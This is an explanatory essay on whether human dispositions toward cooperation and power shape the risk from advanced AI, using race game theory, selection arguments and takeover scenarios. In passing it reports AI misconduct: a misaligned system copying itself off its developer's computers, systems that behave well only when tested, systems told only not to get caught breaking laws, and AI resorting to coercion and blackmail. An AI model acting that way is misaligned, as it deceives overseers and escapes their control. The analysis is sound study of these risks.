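# How human social dispositions affect the risks from advanced AI

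## Social dispositions and how they could change the risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Many researchers think it could cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over events, or a tyranny that nobody can remove. They disagree about how much this danger depends on the dispositions of the people involved. Some attribute it to the technology and the competition to build it first. If they are right, the character of the companies and governments involved makes little difference. Others think the danger depends heavily on how those companies and governments treat one another and on what their leaders want power for.

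### What a social disposition is

A social disposition is a lasting tendency in how a person, organisation or society approaches power, cooperation and coordination. A single generous or ruthless act is not enough to establish one, because it may have other causes.

The evidence that social dispositions are stable is strongest for individuals. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a study of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, found that willingness to give something up to benefit others is stable across settings and over time. The experiments could not show whether this stability comes from genes or environment.

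A company can have a disposition that none of its employees has. Sociologists call it "normalisation of deviance" when staff slowly come to accept departures from their own standards because nothing has gone wrong yet. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), companies that build AI may be prone to drift toward failure in this way without negligence or malice, and may complete every safety process while they drift. The argument draws on three past technological disasters. These are evidence of a mechanism but little evidence of its frequency, because they leave out any companies that had the same habits and came through unharmed.

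It is harder to be sure that a state has a disposition. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first may reflect a lasting disposition toward restraint, though Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that its recent nuclear build-up has cast doubt on the policy. If China's restraint ends once its arsenal is large, it was a response to circumstances rather than a disposition.

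Three other things produce the same behaviour as dispositions do, and people often confuse them.

Psychologists can measure people's social dispositions separately from their beliefs about what others will do. In the experiment in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, participants reported their beliefs by estimating how many tokens other players would keep or invest. To measure their dispositions, the experiment also had them divide points between themselves and an anonymous stranger who made no choices, so expectations about the stranger's behavior could not affect the division. One item offered 500 points each (pro-social), 550 for oneself and 350 for the stranger (individualistic), or 500 for oneself and 100 for the stranger (competitive, since it gives up 50 points to widen the gap).

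A government's decision also depends on both its values and its estimates of the risks. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States on the verge of building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. It puts the chance of losing control of the system at 10% and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20%. It counts Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control, so it builds, since 10% is less than 20%. If it put the second chance at only 5%, it would refrain, even though its values had not changed. It would also refrain if it kept the 20% estimate but counted loss of control, which could end humanity, as three times as bad as Chinese dominance, assuming China would run the same 10% risk of losing control. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 from building and 0.2 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.24 from refraining. An observer who saw only the decision could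 not tell whether the government's estimates or its values had changed.

*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, cites a meta-analysis in which 81 of 82 papers reported that pro-social people cooperate significantly more than self-interested people. The review also reports that economic incentives for cooperation bring self-interested people to a similar level, so strong enough incentives can outweigh a real difference in disposition. But because those experiments rewarded cooperation and an AI race rewards defection, they don't show that pro-social people would be as easily swayed to defect. There is also no dependable rule for which traits matter in which situations. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* tested a leading theory of this in six economic games and found mixed results.

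An institution is a set of rules and a means of applying them, such as an inspection regime under a treaty. Inspectors can keep two hostile governments to an agreement without making either less hostile. Institutions still depend partly on social dispositions, because people have to want an institution before they will set one up. Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle to controlling superintelligence than any technical problem of verification.

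### Advanced AI and the four classes of risk

Definitions of advanced AI differ mainly in how capable a system must be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence, a higher level of capability, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, so an aligned system can still do harm if those intentions are harmful.

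Researchers commonly sort the dangers of advanced AI into four classes. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) calls them misuse, accidents, agential risks and structural risks. Shah and colleagues use nearly the same classes, with slightly different names.

- Misuse is deliberate harm by a person who uses AI as a tool, for instance a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with its help.
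- Accidents are harms that neither the people nor the system foresaw. An AI agent that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.
- Agential risks come from AI agents that act against human intentions. Shah and colleagues call this class misalignment and define it as harm that the system causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. At the extreme is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
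- Structural risk comes from the incentives and institutions around a technology, with no single accident or misuse as its cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added this class because some dangers fitted neither of the older two. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give the "flash crash" of 2010 as a case of harm without a responsible party: trading algorithms from many companies interacted and within minutes took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market.

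The classes overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it off its developer's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Other schemes use different criteria. Critch and Russell, for example, sort risks by who is accountable and whether they meant harm.

Human dispositions affect each class of risk differently. In misuse, a person's wish to do harm is the direct cause. In accidents, the relevant disposition is how careful people are. When an AI agent acts against human intentions, the link is less direct because the system does the damage, but dispositions still affect how thoroughly developers check the system and whether they build it before anyone can align it. For structural risk, Shah and colleagues list the key driver as "Incentives, culture, etc.", which groups incentives with culture even though the question here is what effect each has separately.

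### What it would mean for the risk to depend on dispositions

Nobody doubts that social dispositions have some influence on the risk from advanced AI, but whether the risk depends on them substantially is disputed. It does if a realistic change in dispositions would change the probability of catastrophe by much while the technology stayed the same, including how hard alignment is, what it takes to build a superintelligence, and what a superintelligence could do. A change is realistic if it stays within the range of dispositions that actual companies and governments have, or could acquire in the time available.

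A simple decomposition shows where the movement could come from. Let B be the event that someone builds superintelligence before it is safe, meaning before anyone can reliably align it. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if B happens, and q₀ the probability if it does not. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(B) × q + (1 − P(B)) × q₀

The term q₀ is not zero, because people could misuse an aligned system and humanity could suffer a catastrophe from other causes while it waits. The table gives three worked examples with invented numbers.

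| Case | P(B) | q | q₀ | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals distrust one another and race | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60 |
| Rivals mostly hold back | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30 |
| One power forces everyone to hold back, then abuses its position | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58 |

In all three rows, an unsafe superintelligence is 90% likely to be catastrophic whoever builds it. Dispositions don't change q, but the total in the middle row is still half that in the top row, because dispositions change how likely anyone is to build it. A high q makes P(B) matter more, because each percentage point off P(B) lowers the total by q − q₀ of a point, which here is three quarters. To conclude that dispositions are unimportant, someone who thinks unsafe superintelligence means near-certain death would also need to show that competition will keep P(B) high whatever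 people are like.

The bottom row shows why looking at P(B) alone can mislead. If the method used to stop a race gives a few actors unchecked power, q₀ rises, which can erase almost all of the gain.

Roussel and colleagues base their analysis on a similar separation. They assume a fixed 15% chance of catastrophe if states race, based on surveys of experts, and work out when a self-interested state would choose to pause.

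### When trust changes the outcome

Whether rivals hold back depends partly on which game they are playing. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back from superintelligence and racing for it. Each table cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

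| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 10 each. Both players racing is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Trust does not help, because if A becomes certain that B will hold back, A's advantage from racing grows from 1 point to 2.

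In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate. The numbers below come from Katzke and Futerman, whose table makes sense only if the column player's payoff is read first.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference between the tables is that racing alone now brings 2 instead of 12, perhaps because the winner of a race would probably lose control of what it had built. There are two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A does better by holding back whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%.

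Katzke and Futerman conclude that treaty verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on the payoff to a state that holds back alone. If that payoff is −7 instead of 0, p has to exceed one half. Their premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage is a reason to set the payoff very low.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if every man keeps his post, though any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear that the partner won't cooperate, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed. Reassuring players about their partners therefore removes the reason to defect in a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma may still defect out of greed.

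Trust is a belief, though, and a change of disposition can lead states to hold back when a change of belief cannot. If each state in the prisoner's dilemma gave the other's payoff more than a fifth of the weight it gives its own, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other did. Trust without such concern would lead them to hold back only if the prize for winning alone were small enough. Formal models of AI races are largely attempts to work out how large that prize is.

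### Four views

Researchers have taken four main positions on how much social dispositions affect the risk. The first is that technology and competition determine it, because any superintelligence built soon would be fatal and whoever holds back loses ground. In a story by Critch and Russell, for example, firms that keep human workers at the centre of their operations fall behind automated competitors. The second, held by Katzke and Futerman, is that trust and expectations determine whether rivals race at all, because informed states would prefer mutual restraint. The third is that the main danger comes from people who seek power, so successful alignment would not guarantee safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that aligned AI with general intelligence creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. The fourth, from Sornette, Lera and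 Wu (2026) in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, is that AI systems learn human dispositions from human writing, including coercion and blackmail, and can reproduce them under the kinds of pressure that lead people to use them.

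## The view that technology and competition set the risk

People who think social dispositions matter little rely mainly on two arguments. The technical argument is that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, however good its builders' intentions. The selection argument is that competition removes anyone who holds back, so dangerous practices spread even if most people would rather avoid them. The technical argument depends on the selection argument because a superintelligence is dangerous only if somebody builds it.

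### Why the builder's character might make no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any group makes a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, however careful the group is.

The argument begins with how developers make modern AI systems. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the system scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They understand the procedure much better than they understand the resulting numbers.

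Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks tends to make it behave as though it wants things, in that it keeps working towards a result and finds ways around obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these wants to differ from what the developers intended, because many different goals would earn the same scores during training. They compare this with human evolution. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and they later invented sweeteners that supply none.

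Whatever the system's goals are, it could probably achieve them more fully with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch it off. Very few of its possible goals would be best served by keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose the resulting conflict as surely as the best human chess players lose to modern chess programs. Developers would not get a second attempt. They can test safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to trust those methods on the first system that is strong enough to do so.

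Good intentions don't change any of these steps. A conscientious company using the same training procedure would get a system with equally unpredictable goals. In the earlier decomposition, q (the probability of catastrophe once someone builds an unsafe superintelligence) would be close to 1 for every builder.

Critics doubt that q is so high. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thought its case depended on unsettled points. Even people who share the alarm disagree about how disaster would happen. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rejects the idea that any misalignment means doom, and expects a system with one senseless obsession to do badly in a world with many other AI systems. That objection applies only if several systems of similar ability exist at the time, because a system far ahead of the rest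 could pursue its obsession without losing to competitors.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, q is 1. With q₀, the probability of catastrophe if nobody builds, still at 0.15, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.66 if the probability that someone builds, P(B), is 0.6, and 0.32 if P(B) is 0.2. Their technical argument sets the risk once somebody builds, but people still decide whether anybody does. Care during construction therefore would not reduce the risk, but willingness to refrain from building would.

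Someone who only half believes the argument also has a reason to value care. If P(B) is 0.6 and a careful builder could lower q from 0.9 to 0.5, the total would fall from 0.60 to 0.36.

Yudkowsky and Soares act as if the choice is still open. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) says their claim is about the current trajectory, and they campaign for governments to leave it. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public might be ready to rise up against AI if someone put the case clearly. Yudkowsky has also sounded much less hopeful. In a 2022 post quoted by Kraus, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The prediction that humanity won't try very hard is about people, and no fact about how AI systems work could establish it.

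### How refusing costs ground

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a general form of the selection argument, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and society adjusts to it. Scholars mostly use that label as a criticism, but Dafoe took the view seriously and proposed competition as its mechanism. States that adopt a more effective technology win wars, and firms that do so win customers. Their rivals copy them, lose territory or market share, or disappear. After enough rounds of competition, the survivors resemble one another, whatever they originally wanted.

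Dafoe limited his theory to large scales. According to the summary in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), competition constrains large-scale outcomes even if everyone is free locally to make uncompetitive choices for a time. One state might do without a useful weapon for a generation, but a whole system of rival states is unlikely to do without it for centuries. At smaller scales, people's interests and values can decide the outcome. Dafoe treated his theory as a special case of a broader account of selection that allows for both influences.

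It is unclear which scale suits AI. A few companies and governments could decide within a few years whether anyone builds superintelligence, whereas determinists best explain history that involves larger groups and longer periods. But competition could eliminate as many cautious actors in a few years as it used to in a century, if AI speeds it up enough.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure on states is real. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when states compete more. Most of that technology already existed abroad, so the finding is more relevant to how fast AI would spread than to whether a government would create something it feared. It also implies that the pressure varies, and that states could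 lose less by holding back if competition between them eased.

Companies feel the pressure through prices. Suppose a freight company's managers think it dangerous to let AI systems run a business without human checks. If we combine the accounts of Hendrycks, Critch and Russell, and Kulveit and colleagues, the company would lose ground roughly as follows.

1. A rival lets AI systems set prices, plan routes and hire staff. Its managers check the decisions carefully at first. After months without a visible mistake the checks look like waste, and they drop them.
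2. The rival's costs fall and it answers customers faster. Investors move their money to it, because it can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
3. Other companies copy the rival. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because their deals go through faster, so the cautious company loses suppliers and partners as well as customers.
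4. Fewer people train for work that they expect machines to take. Skilled staff become harder to find, and going back to human checks becomes more expensive for everyone.
5. The cautious company drops its rule or closes. Its managers may still believe that the practice is dangerous.

Competition favours companies that run without human checks only if the harm is delayed or falls mostly on other people. If running without them quickly bankrupted a company, competition would favour caution.

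The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend natural selection beyond biology, shows how fast the practice would spread. Let z be 1 for a company that uses the dangerous practice and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the factor by which a company grows in a year. Weighted by company size, the average of z is the practice's market share. Its yearly change is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

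where w̄ is average growth. The term with the covariance measures selection, the tendency of users to outgrow non-users. The other term measures companies changing their practice.

Suppose users have half the market and grow by 10% a year while the others stand still. Selection then adds 2.4 percentage points to their share in the first year, and after 20 years they have 87% of the market. If inspectors also make 5% of users give up the practice each year, that removes 2.6 points in the first year, slightly more than selection adds, and the users' share gradually falls to 45%. The practice would die out if inspectors converted more than about 9% of users a year. But if users doubled in size every year, inspectors would have to convert more than half of them annually to end it. The figures are invented, but they show that imperfect enforcement can outweigh a modest competitive advantage and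 may fail against a very large one.

For states at war, the advantage might be very large. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe that using autonomous weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, and that holding back while the enemy does not would mean certain defeat. They would go ahead unless they considered loss of control more than ten times as bad as defeat. Some would, since loss of control might kill everyone, but people fighting for their country's survival often treat defeat as the end of everything too.

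### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to the AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies adapt them to different tasks, base new versions on old ones, and copy whichever versions work best.

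The traits that spread may not be good for people. Hendrycks compares an AI system instructed not to break the law with one instructed only not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options and will sometimes earn more, so more companies will use it. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they have any intentions. A new generation of AI takes far less time to produce than a human generation, so selection could transform the population of AI systems within a few years.

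Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. Developers later turned to deep learning, which gave them more capable and versatile systems whose reasoning they could no longer follow. This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that they did so against their better judgement, since few of them thought a chess program was dangerous.

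Lewontin's conditions also don't determine which traits selection favors. That depends on who decides which variants get copied. Dogs, for example, met the conditions, and people bred them to obey. As long as customers, companies and regulators decide which AI systems get copied, their preferences affect which systems spread, and a public that refused to use dishonest systems would select for honest ones.

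Hendrycks answers that competition pushes people to hand more of these decisions to AI, and that people can select only against misconduct they detect. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests, and an AI system that behaved well only during tests would pass them in the same way. The second answer is stronger because it applies even to people who are determined to be careful.

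Yet Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is fixed. He leaves open how strong the selection will be, but expects it to be strong if AI systems adapt quickly, if many different ones exist, or if economic or international competition is intense. He urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure.

### Harm that nobody intends

Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI into six types, which helps to show how much of the danger could be explained by selection. The first type is diffusion of responsibility, where no single group is accountable for the technology. If one group is accountable, the type depends on whether that group foresaw a large effect, foresaw harm, intended harm, and was acting for a state. These five types are effects bigger than the creators expected, effects worse than they expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation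 by criminals, and weaponisation by states.

The selection argument fits diffusion of responsibility best. Effects that surprise the creators come from bad forecasts, and the other three types depend directly on what people are willing to do to others. Competition could still make them more common, for instance by rewarding companies that ignore the harm they cause. But even if the selection argument is entirely correct, some routes to catastrophe would still depend on someone's choices.

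Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with a story about a "production web". Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply one another with everything they need. By imitating human managers, their software has learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. People benefit from cheap products for years, but board members gradually become unsure whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time they are certain, everyone depends on the companies for basic needs and no one can stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

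In one step of the story, people fail to agree on when and how much to slow down. That step has more to do with people than with machines or markets. Critch and Russell say preventing such outcomes takes regulatory foresight and coordination. They compare the problem to lead in food, where no single meal does noticeable harm and only a regulator can see and stop the slow damage.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the regulator to fail too. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, so companies have customers with money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does the work, people lose this bargaining power,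 even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

In the milder version of the outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence over events. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems use those resources more profitably.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation will also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Limits on AI would therefore be mostly stopgaps, and if countries adopted them alone, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least power.

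The best real-world evidence for this view comes from states that depend on oil revenue, whose governments tend to answer less to their citizens because they need less from them. Norway is an important exception. It has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that produced them. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police, army and civil service. A fully automated state would not need its citizens for this work, and no country has tested whether democratic habits would survive that change.

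### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička accepts that Kulveit and colleagues describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but objects that all the feedback they include makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, they say little about strikes, political movements, backlash and open conflict, any of which could slow or reverse the process.

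Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. Fear of advanced AI could even cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before anyone builds such AI. A prediction of disaster might then turn out false because it led people to prevent the disaster.

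This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect people to succeed. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes, and a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment remains possible and offers no systematic way to predict when each kind of resistance would succeed.

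Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and surveillance to make protest less effective. If they are right, the timing of resistance matters a great deal. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a mutiny frightens a government that needs soldiers. Public anger could therefore stop the process early on but achieve nothing once AI had replaced workers and soldiers.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, while China's Communist Party can control both companies and public debate. Whether this divergence protects anyone depends on how regions that restrict AI fare against their rivals. Such a region might stay prosperous and independent, and others might then copy it. Or it might fall so far behind that it has to give up its restrictions, as Dafoe's theory suggests.

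### Technologies that people have held back from

Some people deny that anyone has to build a dangerous machine just because it is possible. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people who fear such a machine usually think of building a safer one sooner, though they could also try to stop anyone from building it. She considers this an obvious option and not especially hard to imagine in the real world. Past cases of restraint support her view, though some are much more like AI than others.

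The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest parallel in stakes. Hendrycks credits international enforcement with stopping several countries from getting them. A bomb needs rare material and large facilities, so inspectors know what to look for. But the great powers that already had the bomb mostly kept it. Enforcement limited the number of owners but did not prevent the invention. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill everyone even if it had only one owner.

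A ban without inspectors can fail, as the ban on biological weapons did. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then ran a large secret programme for years. Restraint has held better with human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and have cloned many other mammals since, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. This is a weak test of the selection argument, however, because a company or army would gain little from cloning people.

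Commercial aviation is a better test, because airlines compete fiercely. American regulators must approve a new aircraft before it enters service, so no manufacturer can gain by skipping the safety checks. Hendrycks reports that aviation deaths in the United States fell by 95% in 20 years. But regulators wrote many of their safety rules after crashes, and a catastrophe with advanced AI might leave nobody to learn from it.

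None of these technologies offered both cheaper labour in almost every industry and a military advantage. But AI may also differ in a way that favours restraint. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race. Rivals who believed this would have much less to gain by racing, and might be playing an assurance game.

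### When selection leaves room for choice

The pace of competition matters most for harms that need many participants, such as a gradual handover of the economy to AI. If cautious companies lose a few per cent of their market each year, voters and regulators have time to notice and respond. But if those companies lose half their market in a year, they will have closed or abandoned their caution before a legislature can pass a law.

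The number of actors matters most when one of them could cause the catastrophe alone. Suppose each developer able to build superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given period. The chance that at least one builds it is 14% with three such developers and 64% with 20, even though each is equally restrained in both cases. Anything that lets more developers reach the frontier, such as cheaper computing power, therefore makes good dispositions less effective. But keeping the number small is also dangerous, because it leaves a few people with great power.

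Rules help only if somebody can detect violations and impose a penalty larger than the profit from breaking them. Caution then becomes more profitable, so competition encourages it. The rules must also cover the main competitors, because companies that obey them may still lose to foreign rivals that don't.

Researchers could gather better evidence on the gradual form of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. Researchers could use such figures to compare companies that keep human checks with similar companies that drop them, in countries with and without strict rules. The selection argument would gain a lot of support if the cautious companies shrank or dropped their checks in almost every country. It would be much weaker if they kept their checks without shrinking wherever governments enforced the rules.

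For superintelligence, the most informative evidence would be a halt that outsiders could verify and that every capable developer kept to for years, while still having the means and commercial incentive to build it. That would show that competition does not force developers to build it. It is much harder to test whether an unsafe superintelligence would kill everyone, since the only direct test is to build one.

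## The view that trust and expectations decide whether rivals race

Some people think rivals themselves create much of the pressure to compete, through what they believe about one another. In the selection argument, by contrast, states and companies cannot escape this pressure. If rivals' beliefs do create much of it, good evidence that a rival was holding back could stop a race even if the technology stayed the same.

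### Fear between states

The idea is much older than the worry about AI. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening one another. They live under anarchy, which in political science means that no higher authority can enforce their promises. When one state arms for its own protection, its neighbours can't be sure of its purpose, so they feel less safe and arm too. This seems to confirm the first state's fears.

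Jervis thought the security dilemma was severe in some periods and mild in others, partly because of technology. It is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A peaceful state then has to move early to be safe, and has no way to show that it is peaceful. Advanced AI could produce both conditions, because a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to disarm the others, and the same data centre can train a medical system or a military one.

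Alexander Wendt gave beliefs a larger role. In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), he argued that states learn to see one another as threats from how they have treated one another, and that they could learn to see one another differently. In his view, anarchy does not in itself make them compete for power. His later book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, distinguishes systems in which states see each other as enemies, rivals or friends, and lists "common fate" among the things that can change one kind of system into another. Two governments would have a common fate in this sense if both expected superintelligence to kill their citizens, whoever built it.

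One problem, which Wendt recognised, is that a single predatory state would force the others to respond. Fiammenghi, in a critique that borrows Wendt's title, calls the claim about anarchy trivially true. If every state refused to compete, there would be no competition. But no government can bring that about alone, and each has to choose while still unsure what the others want.

### How talk of a race could start one

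Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking about one. A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Talk of a race could have the same effects by persuading people that they are already in one. A government that hears its rival is racing may fund a crash programme and cut off the rival's supplies, and a rival that was not racing may then start to. A commentary from CNAS (2019), an American think tank, held that the perception of a race was more dangerous to each country than falling behind.

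There is some evidence that Americans have exaggerated China's part in the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story of a race to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

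Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not obviously seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They warn that the United States could goad it into starting. The two accounts are not fully independent, since both draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work. Both also rely mostly on public documents and visible conduct, which might not reveal a secret programme. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, though their companies spend far less on it than American ones.

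It is harder to show that talk of a race has changed what China does. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American government's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Actions have probably had more effect than talk. According to Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, American technology controls and China's responses are already reinforcing each other. But that spiral concerns technological power in general, and could continue even if neither government wanted superintelligence.

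Some people also profit from the belief in a race, so it is not just an honest mistake. When California considered a bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models before release, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. What officials mean by "race" can also change. Members of the Biden administration feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is near, and one of them, David Sacks, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Reassurance about China's plans for superintelligence would not end a contest for customers, and companies might build superintelligence while competing for those customers.

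### What makes developers willing to cooperate

Companies face a similar problem with one another. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, say a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. It can still compete in every other way. Let *a* be what a company expects to gain if it and its rival both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If it thinks the rival will take care with probability *p*, it should take care when

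pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, this is the same as

p > (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)]

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the confidence a company needs in its rival before care becomes worthwhile. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is more trust (a higher *p*), and the other four are changes in the payoffs: bigger gains from mutual care, smaller losses for a company that takes care alone, smaller gains from exploiting a careful rival, and bigger losses when everyone cuts corners.

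Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 10, 0, 8 and 4. The threshold is 67%, so a company that is 50% confident that its rival will take care will cut corners. If a new liability law reduces *c* to 5, the threshold falls to 44% and the same company takes care, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves. A company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and a company that visibly stops trusting gives the rival a reason to stop too. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, because a misunderstanding could otherwise make trust collapse. Repeated dealings also help, since a company that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later. But if AI advanced so quickly that one leap decided the outcome, the rival might have no chance to retaliate. Close competition also makes cooperation harder,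 because cutting corners is then more likely to win the race.

The historical examples suggest that companies cooperate better when a government oversees them. The nuclear power industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, which is one of the better-regarded cases of self-regulation. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest the difference may be due to a federal regulator, which could monitor the nuclear scheme and punish offenders.

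### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that people who want the United States to race already hold beliefs that are reasons not to race.

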